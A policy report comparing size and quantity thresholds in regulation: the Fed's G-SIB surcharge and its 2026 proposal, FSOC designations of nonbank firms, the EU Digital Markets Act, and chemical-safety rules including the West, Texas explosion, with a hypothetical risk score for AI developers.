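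Second, method 2 multiplies the other indicators by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a total that changes every year. The Fed based the coefficients on global totals for 2012 and 2013. A bank's score then depends only on its own activity, so the bank can predict how much capital a new line of business will require. But inflation and economic growth push banks' scores up, just as they push banks over fixed dollar thresholds.

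Scores under the two methods have diverged. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve considers part of the increase in method 2 scores spurious, because systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept" and the economy and the banking system grew over the same period.

That argument judges method 2 against method 1, which cannot detect growth that the largest banks share. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, their method 1 scores would stay the same. The Fed's case is stronger when it compares banks' size with that of the economy, since that comparison does not depend on other banks.

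### What the Fed proposed in March 2026

The Fed proposed five main changes to the surcharge:

| Feature | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Method 2 coefficients | Fixed since 2015 | One cut by a factor of 1.2, then annual indexing to nominal GDP |
| Short-term funding score | Divided by risk-weighted assets; about 30% of method 2 scores | Dollar amount only; about 20% of scores |
| Most indicators | Value on 31 December | Average of daily or monthly values over the year |
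| Steps in the method 2 surcharge | 0.5 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Measurement of some indicators | Existing definitions | Revised definitions, including for cross-border derivatives |

The cut, by a factor of 1.2, matches the gap of about 20 percentage points that opened between the two methods after 2019. A bank with 420 points from size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity would have 350 after the cut. Indexing would then hold a bank's score steady if its activities grew in line with the economy. The Fed would use three-year averages of GDP and would not raise the coefficients in a prolonged contraction, so that a recession does not push capital requirements up just as banks are making losses. It also asked for views on indexing to consumer prices instead, but scores would then still tend to rise, because the economy usually grows faster than prices.

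The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) presents the smaller steps as a way to reduce cliff effects. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets currently needs another $5 billion of common equity when its method 2 score moves up a band. Under the proposal, it would need another $1 billion at each step, though the steps would come more often. The smaller steps would also weaken the motive for window dressing, since a bank just above a threshold would gain less by getting below it.

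Banks would average daily values for derivatives, trading securities and most dealings with other financial firms, which they can adjust quickly. They would average month-end values for custody, Level 3 assets, securities outstanding and cross-border activity. Monthly figures should be enough for Level 3 assets because they are hard to sell quickly. For cross-border claims, daily reporting would be expensive because banks sometimes have to trace guarantors and collateral by hand. A bank could still trim those claims at each month-end, but it would have to do so twelve times a year to get the benefit it now gets from doing so once.

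The banks disagreed about the change to short-term funding. Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about removing risk-weighted assets from the calculation, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the removal. They probably disagreed because dividing by risk-weighted assets favours a bank with a large loan book over an investment bank with similar funding.

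The comment period closed on 18 June. In July, Bowman (2026) said in *Modernizing Financial Regulation* that the Fed was evaluating the comments. She described indexing as fulfilling a commitment from 2015, when the Fed adopted the surcharge and promised to review the coefficients periodically. According to EconoTimes, she testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finalise the rule shortly, but she gave no date. The current surcharges therefore still apply.

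The international method is changing too. In 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on replacing year-end values with averages over the year, and saw benefits in daily averaging. On 16 October 2026 it published its final measures against window dressing and opened a consultation on the method as a whole (Basel Committee, 2026). In *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, Walker (2026) found that raising the threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion would cut by 60% the number of banks that report their indicators without being scored.

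European banks have a separate interest in the outcome. Mok (2026), in *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*, reports that an EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border activity for scoring purposes and that the consultation could make such preferential treatment permanent. Whether business between two EU countries counts as cross-border is both a political and a statistical question, because it depends on whether authorities there would wind up a failing bank together.

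### A score for AI developers

Part of the Basel Committee's reasoning applies to AI developers. Like a bank, a developer that maximises its own profit has little reason to count the harm it might do to others, and a single number is a poor measure of how much others depend on it. A regulator could measure a rough counterpart to each Basel category. The index below, both developers and all the figures are invented. Kestrel is a large company whose models are widely used, and Pell Labs is a small one with few customers.

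| Category | Counterpart for AI | Total for all developers | Kestrel | Pell Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | AI chips owned or rented | 20 million | 3 million (1,500 points) | 40,000 (20 points) |
| Cross-border activity | Weekly users outside the home country | 2 billion | 400 million (2,000) | 1 million (5) |
| Interconnectedness | Businesses that build products on the developer's models | 5 million | 1 million (2,000) | 5,000 (10) |
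| Substitutability | Hospitals, banks and utilities with no tested alternative | 10,000 | 2,500 (2,500) | 10 (10) |
| Complexity | Hours a month that AI agents work unattended | 4 billion | 800 million (2,000) | 6 million (15) |
| **Score** | | | **2,000** | **12** |

A regulator could not use the banks' cut-off of 130 for AI developers. The scores in a sample add up to 10,000 if no cap applies, so the average is about 133 with 75 banks but 500 with 20 developers. In a field with few firms, even an unimportant one might score above 130. The regulator would have to choose a new cut-off, and could not derive it from the shares alone.

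The ranking is sensible for some purposes. If Kestrel went bankrupt or its data centres failed, a million businesses would lose a service they had built on, and 2,500 hospitals, banks and utilities would have no tested replacement. If Pell Labs closed, few people outside it would notice. A score like this could help regulators decide which developers must keep backup capacity, give customers notice before withdrawing a model, or plan for an orderly closure.

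The Basel score measures the harm a firm's failure would cause, but much of the risk from AI comes from models that work. Suppose that Pell's model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that Kestrel's is equally capable but has much better safeguards. Pell then needs supervision more urgently, yet its score is less than a hundredth of Kestrel's. Closing Pell might not end the danger either, because if it had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), anyone with a copy could keep using the model.

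Adding a sixth category for dangerous capability would not solve this as long as the score is based on shares. Suppose five developers, including Kestrel and Pell, each have a model that tests show can help make such a virus. Each gets a fifth of the points in the new category, or 2,000. A year later, another 15 developers have such a model, so the score for each of the 20 in that category is 500.

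| | Five developers pass the test | Twenty developers pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's score | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Pell's score | 343 | 93 |

Pell's score falls by almost three-quarters, although its model has not changed and four times as many developers now have a dangerous model. A regulator can use shares to rank firms, but not to determine whether none of them is dangerous or all of them are. This weakness matters less for banks, because a bank's importance depends partly on how much of the market others could take over.

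Fixed coefficients, as in method 2, would stop Pell's score from falling when its rivals caught up. But the regulator would then have to decide how much capability is dangerous, and after that it could apply the test directly to each model. Adding the test result to figures for users and chips would only let low figures offset a high test result, which is essentially why the Fed refused to average indicators for banks below the G-SIB level. Indexing to GDP would also make little sense here, because economic growth does not make a virus less deadly.

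The timetable would also need to change. BNP Paribas's new surcharge applies two years after the date of the figures used to calculate it, and a developer could train, release and replace a model in that time. Averaging, the remedy for window dressing, works for measuring how many businesses depend on a developer but not how capable its models are. If a developer kept a dangerous model on its servers for one week, its yearly average would be close to zero, even though someone could steal the model during that week.

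## Naming firms one by one or using automatic thresholds

A formula decides which global banks face the capital surcharge, and supervisors rarely override it. For large nonbank financial firms, such as insurers and finance companies, the Dodd-Frank Act instead lets US regulators name firms one by one. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, can name a firm whose troubles could endanger the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises that firm and must set enhanced standards for it.

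### The legal test and the stages

The federal judge Rosemary Collyer described the test for designating a firm in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), her ruling on the Council's most contested designation. A firm is eligible if at least 85% of its revenue or 85% of its assets come from financial activities. The Council must then find that either "material financial distress" at the firm or the size, mix or interconnectedness of its activities could threaten US financial stability. It must consider ten factors, including the firm's borrowing, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other regulators already watch it. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto.

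The Council explained the vague terms in its 2012 guidance. Distress meant imminent danger of insolvency or default. A threat to stability meant damage to financial markets severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy". The damage could spread through losses to the firm's creditors and trading partners, through hurried asset sales that push down prices, or through the loss of a service that nobody else could readily provide.

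Under the 2012 guidance, the Council worked in three stages:

1. It screened firms by numbers. A firm went further if it had $50 billion in assets and crossed at least one of five other lines, such as $20 billion of debt or short-term debt equal to 10% of its assets.
2. It studied the remaining firms using public and regulatory information, without telling them.
3. It notified the firms that still worried it, invited evidence, and voted on a proposed designation. A firm could then ask for a hearing before the final vote.

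The Council therefore used bright-line thresholds to choose which firms to examine, though crossing them imposed no duties.

### Four designations and how they ended

| Firm | Designated | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | Council released it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | Council released it in June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | Council released it in October 2018 |
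| MetLife | December 2014 | Court overturned the designation in March 2016 |

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, was the largest US issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, with $43 billion outstanding. The Council feared that if GE Capital defaulted, investors would pull their money out of the funds that held this paper, and then out of short-term lending in general. Over the next three years the company cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding and stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) gives these changes as the reasons for ending the company's designation. The Bipartisan Policy Center called the restructuring "radical surgery" and asked whether another firm would have to go as far. General Electric also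 had commercial reasons to shrink its finance arm, so designation does not fully explain the changes.

AIG's release was more disputed. The insurer, which had received a $182 billion bailout in the financial crisis, did not contest its designation in 2013 and in November 2016 again told the Council that it would not. But in July 2017, with a new Treasury Secretary in office, it asked for release. According to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*, AIG had reduced its debt, derivatives and total assets since 2013 and sold two important businesses. But it remained complex and hard to wind up, and customers could still withdraw cash from many of its policies on demand. In releasing AIG, the Council relied partly on a new analysis of policyholder behavior and concluded from it that withdrawals would probably force fewer asset sales than it had assumed in 2013. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating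 AIG Was a Mistake*, objected that AIG was still a $500 billion company and needed the extra scrutiny.

The Council voted six to three, with one member recused, to end Federal Reserve supervision of AIG. This required two-thirds of the members "then serving", or seven votes if all ten counted. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin ruled that the recused member was not "then serving", which left nine members and made six votes enough. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017) record that the Council backed this reading a week later, again by six to three.

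Prudential contested its designation at a hearing in 2013 and lost. The Council removed the designation five years later, after reassessing how much damage Prudential's distress would do.

### MetLife's case, ground by ground

The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the following year its staff met the insurer 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. The final vote, in December 2014, was nine to one. MetLife sued under a provision that let the court ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that usually favours the government.

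MetLife lost its argument about eligibility. It claimed that foreign insurance did not count as financial activity under the Act, which would have put it below the 85% threshold because more than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were abroad. Collyer rejected the claim, holding that the foreign assets were at least related to financial activities. The Council had pointed out that MetLife itself described foreign subsidiaries as financial in 2000, when it sought a status that required this.

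She then ruled for MetLife on three grounds.

In its guidance, the Council had sorted its analysis into six categories. Three of them, including leverage and short-term funding, were for judging how vulnerable a firm was to distress. For MetLife, the Council used all six only to judge what would happen if the firm were in distress. An agency may change its approach if it acknowledges and explains the change, but the Council insisted that it had not changed its approach.

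The Council had promised to look for significant damage to the economy. Instead it added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife and said they "could" suffer losses, without estimating any. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral. For example, a bank that lends an insurer $10 billion against $9 billion of good collateral has $10 billion of gross exposure but stands to lose about $1 billion. The Council answered that lenders selling the collateral would push prices down. Collyer replied that the Council had not measured that effect either.

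The Financial Stability Oversight Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" had to consider cost. Dodd-Frank tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it finds appropriate. Judge Collyer reasoned that cost could be such a factor, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to fail.

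The Council could address the rulings on vulnerability and harm by rewriting its guidance or doing the missing analysis. The ruling on cost rests on the statute and would be harder to work around, but it is also the most open to challenge. Cost is not one of the ten listed factors, and the argument that expenses increase risk applies better to an expense large enough to weaken an insurer than to ordinary compliance spending. No higher court settled the matter because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018, after the change of administration.

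### Guidance that changes with the administration

The Council has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third rewrite.

| | 2019 | 2023 | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to start | With risky activities across the market; single firms only as a fallback | No fixed order | As in 2019 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood that the firm gets into distress | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |
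| Meaning of a threat to stability | "Severe damage" to the economy | Conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

Under an activities-based approach, the Council looks for a dangerous practice, such as a type of short-term borrowing, and asks existing regulators to deal with it wherever it occurs. According to the 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026), this is fairer to competitors and less likely to push the practice into firms that nobody has named. However, the Council's formal recommendations do not bind regulators, and some activities may have no regulator with the power to act. In 2023 the Council argued that dropping the fixed order would let it respond to threats whatever their source.

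Staff presented possible revisions on 11 December 2025 (RegReport, *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms*, 2025). On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose them (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The proposal also adds a step before the Council considers designation, in which it would tell a firm or its regulators what to fix, generally within 180 days. The law firm Debevoise expected the changes to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026). The Council conceded that starting with activities and weighing costs could delay action against a threat that designation would handle better.

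In July the Council reviewed public comments and was still working to finalise the guidance (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). Its September meeting ended with votes on a budget and minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

No nonbank is currently designated under this power. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted in March that the Council had named no firm in more than a decade. The Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council told auditors that the committee had not met because no company had been selected for designation. In CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), the inspectors general who oversee financial regulators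 accepted this explanation because other committees had kept monitoring risks, and they suggested changing the charter.

### A presumption that firms can contest

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 combines thresholds with designation. It covers "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need in order to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products in rankings, for example, and it must have a compliance function, independent of its business units, whose head reports directly to top management. The underlying test is qualitative, but numbers create a presumption that a company meets it:

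| What makes a company a gatekeeper | When the Act presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5bn in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75bn in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A platform that is an important gateway to customers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
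| An entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company can argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper despite meeting the thresholds, but the Commission may dismiss arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation, which it aims to finish within a year.

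ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption in 2023, but the Commission designated it anyway. ByteDance had argued that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and that its high market value came mainly from its business in China. It also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta with no wider family of services to lock users in, and said that many of its users also used rival networks.

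In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision. The court held that market value was a valid test on its own and that, together with TikTok's many European users, it indicated ByteDance's capacity to make money from them. It accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that the platform had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, even after rivals copied its short-video format. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that they did not change the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

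In September 2023 the Commission accepted other companies' arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, even though they met the thresholds. In April 2024 it also designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few end users to trigger the presumption but eleven times the threshold number of business users.

### How the two methods compare

Automatic thresholds can be faster than naming firms one by one. Almost three years after Dodd-Frank, the Council had not named any nonbank firm (Insurance Journal, 2013). It designated MetLife 17 months after notifying it, and the Federal Reserve had not yet written specific standards for the insurer. By contrast, the Commission designated its first six gatekeepers about two months after the firms' deadline to notify it, and their duties began six months later. A court refused to suspend ByteDance's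 duties while the company sued. But a threshold is fast only against dangers that lawmakers foresaw. If a new type of financial firm became dangerous, the Council could act without waiting for a new law, and it has an emergency power to shorten the process.

**Accuracy.** A size test would treat GE Capital like an equally large lender that had borrowed for 30 years, while the Council could consider GE Capital's reliance on short-term debt. Case-by-case judgment can also produce odd gaps. When the Council released AIG from designation, it cited a model of forced asset sales in which AIG ranked near PNC and Capital One, two banks large enough to face enhanced standards automatically. No firms are currently designated, which could mean that no nonbank is dangerous enough or that the Council has been unwilling to use its power.

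Companies sued under both systems, but the burden of proof differed. The Financial Stability Oversight Council lost to MetLife because it had not estimated the harm. ByteDance lost because the European Commission could rely on a presumption, and the company did not cast enough doubt on it. If a threshold applied automatically and could not be rebutted, a firm would have little to dispute except the measurement.

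**Lobbying.** Thresholds attract lobbying when lawmakers set or revise them, as in the campaign to raise the US bank thresholds. Designation attracts lobbying over the general rules and then over each firm. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would make the Council try other remedies before designating a firm. ThinkAdvisor (2026) listed insurance, securities, investment fund and digital-asset groups among the bill's supporters. Its sponsor, Rep. Bill Foster, argued that because designation is so slow, the bill would help the Council respond sooner (*Rep. Foster's Bipartisan FSOC Improvement Act Passes House*, 2026). It would also give firms another stage at which to argue against designation.

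Automatic thresholds are more predictable for companies. A company can check its own turnover and user numbers against the EU's thresholds, but an insurer cannot work out whether the Council will name it, and the answer may change with the Treasury Secretary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which backed MetLife in court, complained of "years of regulatory whiplash". The Chamber has an interest in weaker rules, but the Council did reverse its guidance in 2023 and now proposes to reverse it again.

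**Avoidance.** Banks can stay just below an asset threshold or shrink for a few days in December. GE Capital had no such number to aim for, so it had to change its business until the Council was satisfied. Firms could still avoid designation by keeping enough of their business outside finance. A company with only 80% of its revenue and 80% of its assets in finance is ineligible, however large, unless the Council uses a separate power against firms that organise themselves to evade the law.

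The best argument for designation is that it can depend on what makes a particular firm dangerous. The Council was worried about GE Capital's debt, and released the firm largely because it got rid of that debt. The best argument for automatic thresholds is that they apply even when officials would rather not act. A designation needs a two-thirds vote and the Treasury Secretary's consent, then has to survive any lawsuit and an annual review, so opponents can block or end it by winning at any one of these stages.

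A rebuttable presumption keeps much of the flexibility of designation while making inaction harder. Suppose Congress had required every nonbank above the Council's screening thresholds to meet enhanced standards unless it could show that its failure would do little harm. MetLife would then have had to estimate the losses that the Council never did. But more firms would have faced strict rules by mistake, at least until they proved their case.

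## Chemical plants: thresholds set by the quantity of hazardous material

Financial regulators sort firms by their assets, their scores or the nature of their business. Chemical safety regulators mostly look at how much of a dangerous substance a single site holds. A family business and a multinational that keep the same amount of chlorine on site generally have the same duties.

Two sets of US rules work this way. Congress required both in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act after several major chemical accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote one to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the other to protect the public.

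### OSHA's process safety standard

OSHA's process safety management standard took effect in 1992. It applies to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above that chemical's threshold quantity. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives thresholds for more than 100 chemicals, including these:

| Chemical | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Phosgene, a poison gas used to make plastics | 100 pounds |
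| Methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in 1984 | 250 pounds |
| Chlorine | 1,500 pounds |
| Anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser and refrigerant | 10,000 pounds |

Under the standard, a pound of phosgene counts as much as 100 pounds of ammonia. The standard also covers many flammable gases and liquids that are not on its list, once there are 10,000 pounds in one location.

An employer above a threshold has 14 groups of duties. Three of them closely resemble the governance duties of banks:

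- **Hazard analysis.** A team must work out what could go wrong, what would happen if the safeguards failed, and how the layout of the site could make an accident worse. The team must include an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.
- **Management of change.** Before altering chemicals, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it. Swapping a part for an equivalent one is exempt.
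- **Audits.** At least every three years, the employer must certify that it has checked its own compliance, and it must document how it corrected any faults.

The standard places these duties on "the employer", without requiring a named executive to answer for them. It also has no tiers, so a site with 1,600 pounds of chlorine has the same list of duties as one with 1,600 tons, while a site with 1,400 pounds has none of them. The employer can match the hazard analysis to the complexity of the process, which slightly reduces the jump in burden at the threshold.

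### The EPA's three program levels

The EPA's Risk Management Program also starts with a list of substances and threshold quantities, but then sorts the covered processes into three levels. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, described the levels in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), its report on a 2013 explosion in Texas. A process belongs in Level 1 if its worst possible release would not significantly affect the public and if, for five years, it has had no accident with specified effects outside the site. A process that does not meet both conditions goes into Level 3 if OSHA's standard covers it or if it belongs to one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining. The rest go into Level 2.

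| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scenario and five-year accident history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Study of hazards | No further study | Hazard review | Full analysis, as under OSHA's standard |
| Formal procedure for managing change | No | No | Yes |
| Compliance audit | No | Every three years | Every three years |
| Person or post with overall responsibility | No | Yes | Yes |

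The tests for these levels depend partly on location, so an ammonia tank in an empty desert might qualify for Level 1 while the same tank beside a school would not. None of the tests depends on the firm's revenue or number of employees. The operator must send the EPA a risk management plan and update it at least every five years.

### The EU's two tiers and the summation rule

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 takes its name from an Italian town where an accident in 1976 exposed thousands of people to dioxin. It sets two limits for each substance:

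| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Bromine | 20 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Ammonium nitrate, off-specification or failing a detonation test | 10 tonnes | 50 tonnes |

The lower of the EU's two thresholds for chlorine is about 15 times OSHA's. OSHA's is smaller partly because its rule is meant to protect workers, who can die in a leak too small to reach the plant's neighbours.

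At both tiers, the operator must notify the authorities of what it holds, name the person in charge of the site and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also prepare an internal emergency plan and submit a safety report showing that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. Operators at both tiers must review the relevant documents before making a change that could significantly affect the danger. Inspectors generally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, according to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

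A site can hold several substances, each below its own limit, and still be dangerous. The directive therefore requires the operator to divide the quantity of each substance on site by its limit and add up the results. If the total is 1 or more, the site is in the tier those limits define.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine. Each is below its lower-tier limit, but the sum is not:

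lower tier: 6 ÷ 10 + 10 ÷ 20 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

upper tier: 6 ÷ 25 + 10 ÷ 100 = 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34

The site is therefore in the lower tier. Cutting its chlorine to 5 tonnes would not take it out of that tier, because the sum would be exactly 1. With 20 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of bromine, the upper-tier sum would be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the site would move to the upper tier even though neither substance had reached its upper-tier threshold.

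Operators do this calculation separately for health, physical (such as explosion) and environmental hazards. Chlorine and bromine count together because both are toxic to breathe. The sum treats half the limit of each as equal to the full limit of either. This assumption is convenient, but it doesn't predict how the two would behave in a fire.

OSHA's standard compares each listed chemical with its own threshold. If a US site held 1,400 pounds each of chlorine and bromine, neither chemical would bring the site under the standard, because the threshold for each is 1,500 pounds. Under a summation rule with the same thresholds, the two quantities, each taken as a fraction of its threshold, would add up to almost 1.9.

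The EU also leaves operators little room to stay below a threshold through temporary reductions, as some banks do at the end of the year. Operators must count the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time. In a draft Q&A on the directive, the European Commission (2016) wrote that even briefly exceeding a limit can bring a site under the directive. Averaging over four quarters, as the US bank rules do, would not suit chemicals, because a tank is as dangerous on the day it is filled as it is a year later.

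### The explosion in West, Texas

West Fertilizer was a small, family-owned distributor in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. It blended fertiliser and sold it to farmers from a wooden building built in 1961. On the evening of 17 April 2013 the building caught fire, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and badly damaged more than 350 homes.

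Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, but it feeds a fire and can detonate when it is hot and contaminated. The CSB concluded that soot, molten asphalt and melted plastic had probably mixed with the heated pile. The wooden bins helped the fire spread, and the building had no sprinklers or fire detection system.

Several federal rules used quantity thresholds that West exceeded, but none of them prevented the accident:

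| Rule | What West held | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety standard | 34,000 pounds of ammonia, against a threshold of 10,000 | Retail facilities were exempt |
| OSHA process safety standard | 80,000 to 120,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate in the building | Not a listed substance |
| EPA Risk Management Program | Ammonia (Level 2) and ammonium nitrate | Only the ammonia was listed |
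| Homeland Security rules against chemical terrorism | Ammonium nitrate, against a reporting threshold of 2,000 pounds | West did not report it |
| OSHA storage rule of 1971 | Ammonium nitrate, against a threshold of 1,000 pounds | OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985 |

OSHA left ammonium nitrate off its process safety list even though the chemical met the agency's criteria. OSHA had decided to include reactive chemicals with either of the two highest danger ratings in a fire-safety code, and ammonium nitrate had the second highest. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) reports that OSHA officials could not explain the omission. In the late 1990s, OSHA staff drafted a proposal to add ammonium nitrate, but the agency dropped the effort, citing "resource constraints and other priorities". The EPA also considered reactive substances, but decided in 1994 that it lacked a good enough technical basis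 for predicting their effects on nearby communities.

When OSHA wrote the standard, it exempted retailers because it reasoned that shops were unlikely to hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The exemption used the type of business as a proxy for quantity, although the standard already had quantity thresholds. OSHA later interpreted "retail" to include any facility that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users. West sold mostly to farmers, so it was exempt even though it held more than three times the threshold quantity of ammonia.

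Listing a substance seemed to affect how people at the site thought about it. West's risk management plan covered only an ammonia leak, according to CSB's *West Preliminary Findings*, and the CSB found that employees and firefighters knew more about the danger from ammonia than from ammonium nitrate. The comparison is useful because the firm, the managers and the town were the same for both chemicals. However, it covers only one site, and investigators interviewed people there after the explosion.

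The storage rule did cover West's ammonium nitrate, but industry representatives told the GAO they had not known it applied to fertiliser, and the CSB found no citations under it between 1999 and the explosion. After the explosion, OSHA cited West for nine serious violations of the rule. The CSB found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at a US site that complied with it, so better enforcement might have helped even without a longer list. But the rule was also weak, since it allowed wooden bins if the operator treated the wood and required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate.

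The owners' record gives some reason to think inspections would have worked. After the EPA cited the company for failing to refile its ammonia plan, the company hired an insurer to write a new one. But the same insurer declined to renew the company's property policy in 2010 because the company had repeatedly ignored safety recommendations, such as replacing corroded wiring.

West's insurance covered only $1 million in damage. The CSB put insurance-related losses at about $230 million and federal disaster aid at more than $16 million. A small firm that can lose only what it owns has little financial reason to prevent an accident that would cost other people hundreds of times as much. This weakens the argument that small firms should face lighter requirements because their resources are limited.

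### What changed after West

In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety. The agencies published advice on storing ammonium nitrate, and in 2014 OSHA gave its inspectors detailed guidance on enforcing the storage rule. In 2016 the CSB recommended that the EPA add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to its list, and that OSHA either add it to the process safety list or strengthen the storage rule.

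In 2015, OSHA issued a memorandum limiting the retail exemption to businesses that sell small quantities to the general public. The fertiliser industry estimated that this would bring more than 3,800 sites under regulation because of their ammonia. Trade groups sued, and a federal appeals court held that the change was a new safety standard because it corrected a particular hazard (Justia's *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016)). The court struck it down because OSHA had not gone through the formal rulemaking process, as Bloomberg Law's *Fertilizer Exemption Guidance Vacated in Win for Agriculture* (2016) reported. The court did not decide whether the exemption was sensible.

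Barab (2017), a former deputy head of OSHA, wrote that the agency had also put off targeted inspections of ammonium nitrate sites while it tried to settle the dispute over the retail exemption and prepare a new enforcement directive.

As of August 2026, the process safety standard still exempted retail facilities and did not list ammonium nitrate, according to the eCFR. The EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and told the CSB that it planned no immediate action, and the CSB closed its recommendation as unmet (CSB's *Status Change Summary*). In February 2023 the EPA said it would evaluate adding ammonium nitrate in a future action, and the next month the CSB listed the recommendation as open again (CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023)).

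In 2024 the EPA tightened the duties of sites already in its program with a rule that added provisions on safer technology, outside audits and employee participation. It announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule (Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, 2026), and in February 2026 it proposed revising many of the new provisions (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The proposal's stated aims include reducing the burden on industry, avoiding duplication and bringing the program closer to OSHA's standard (AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). By August the comment period had closed, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), which expected a final rule later in the year.

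### Small employers and stock just below a threshold

US inspection policy depends partly on the size of the firm, although the thresholds do not. Every year, Congress attaches a condition to OSHA's budget that exempts some small employers from planned safety inspections. OSHA says the 2026 exemption covers employers that have had no more than 10 employees at any time in the past 12 months and whose industry has a below-average rate of serious injuries. Inspectors can still respond to certain events, such as employee complaints and serious accidents. The exemption has not changed in substance since at least 1998, according to a 2024 OSHA directive.

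To estimate how many dangerous sites this exemption could affect, the GAO checked the staff numbers and industry codes of the 1,345 facilities that had reported ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security by August 2013. It found that 60 of them, about 4%, might be exempt. The real number could be higher, because the data exclude sites that failed to report, as West did. The count also doesn't measure how often small sites have accidents.

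In its budget request for 2015, OSHA asked Congress to let it inspect small sites that could have catastrophic accidents. It argued that neither the number of workers nor an industry's injury rate predicts such accidents. OSHA stood to gain authority, but its argument is sound. Injury rates mostly measure frequent, minor accidents, such as falls and cuts, so an industry can have a low rate for decades while storing enough material to destroy a neighbourhood.

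Removing the exemption would not have guaranteed West an inspection. OSHA and its state counterparts had about 2,200 inspectors, who visited around 1% of eight million employers in fiscal year 2012.

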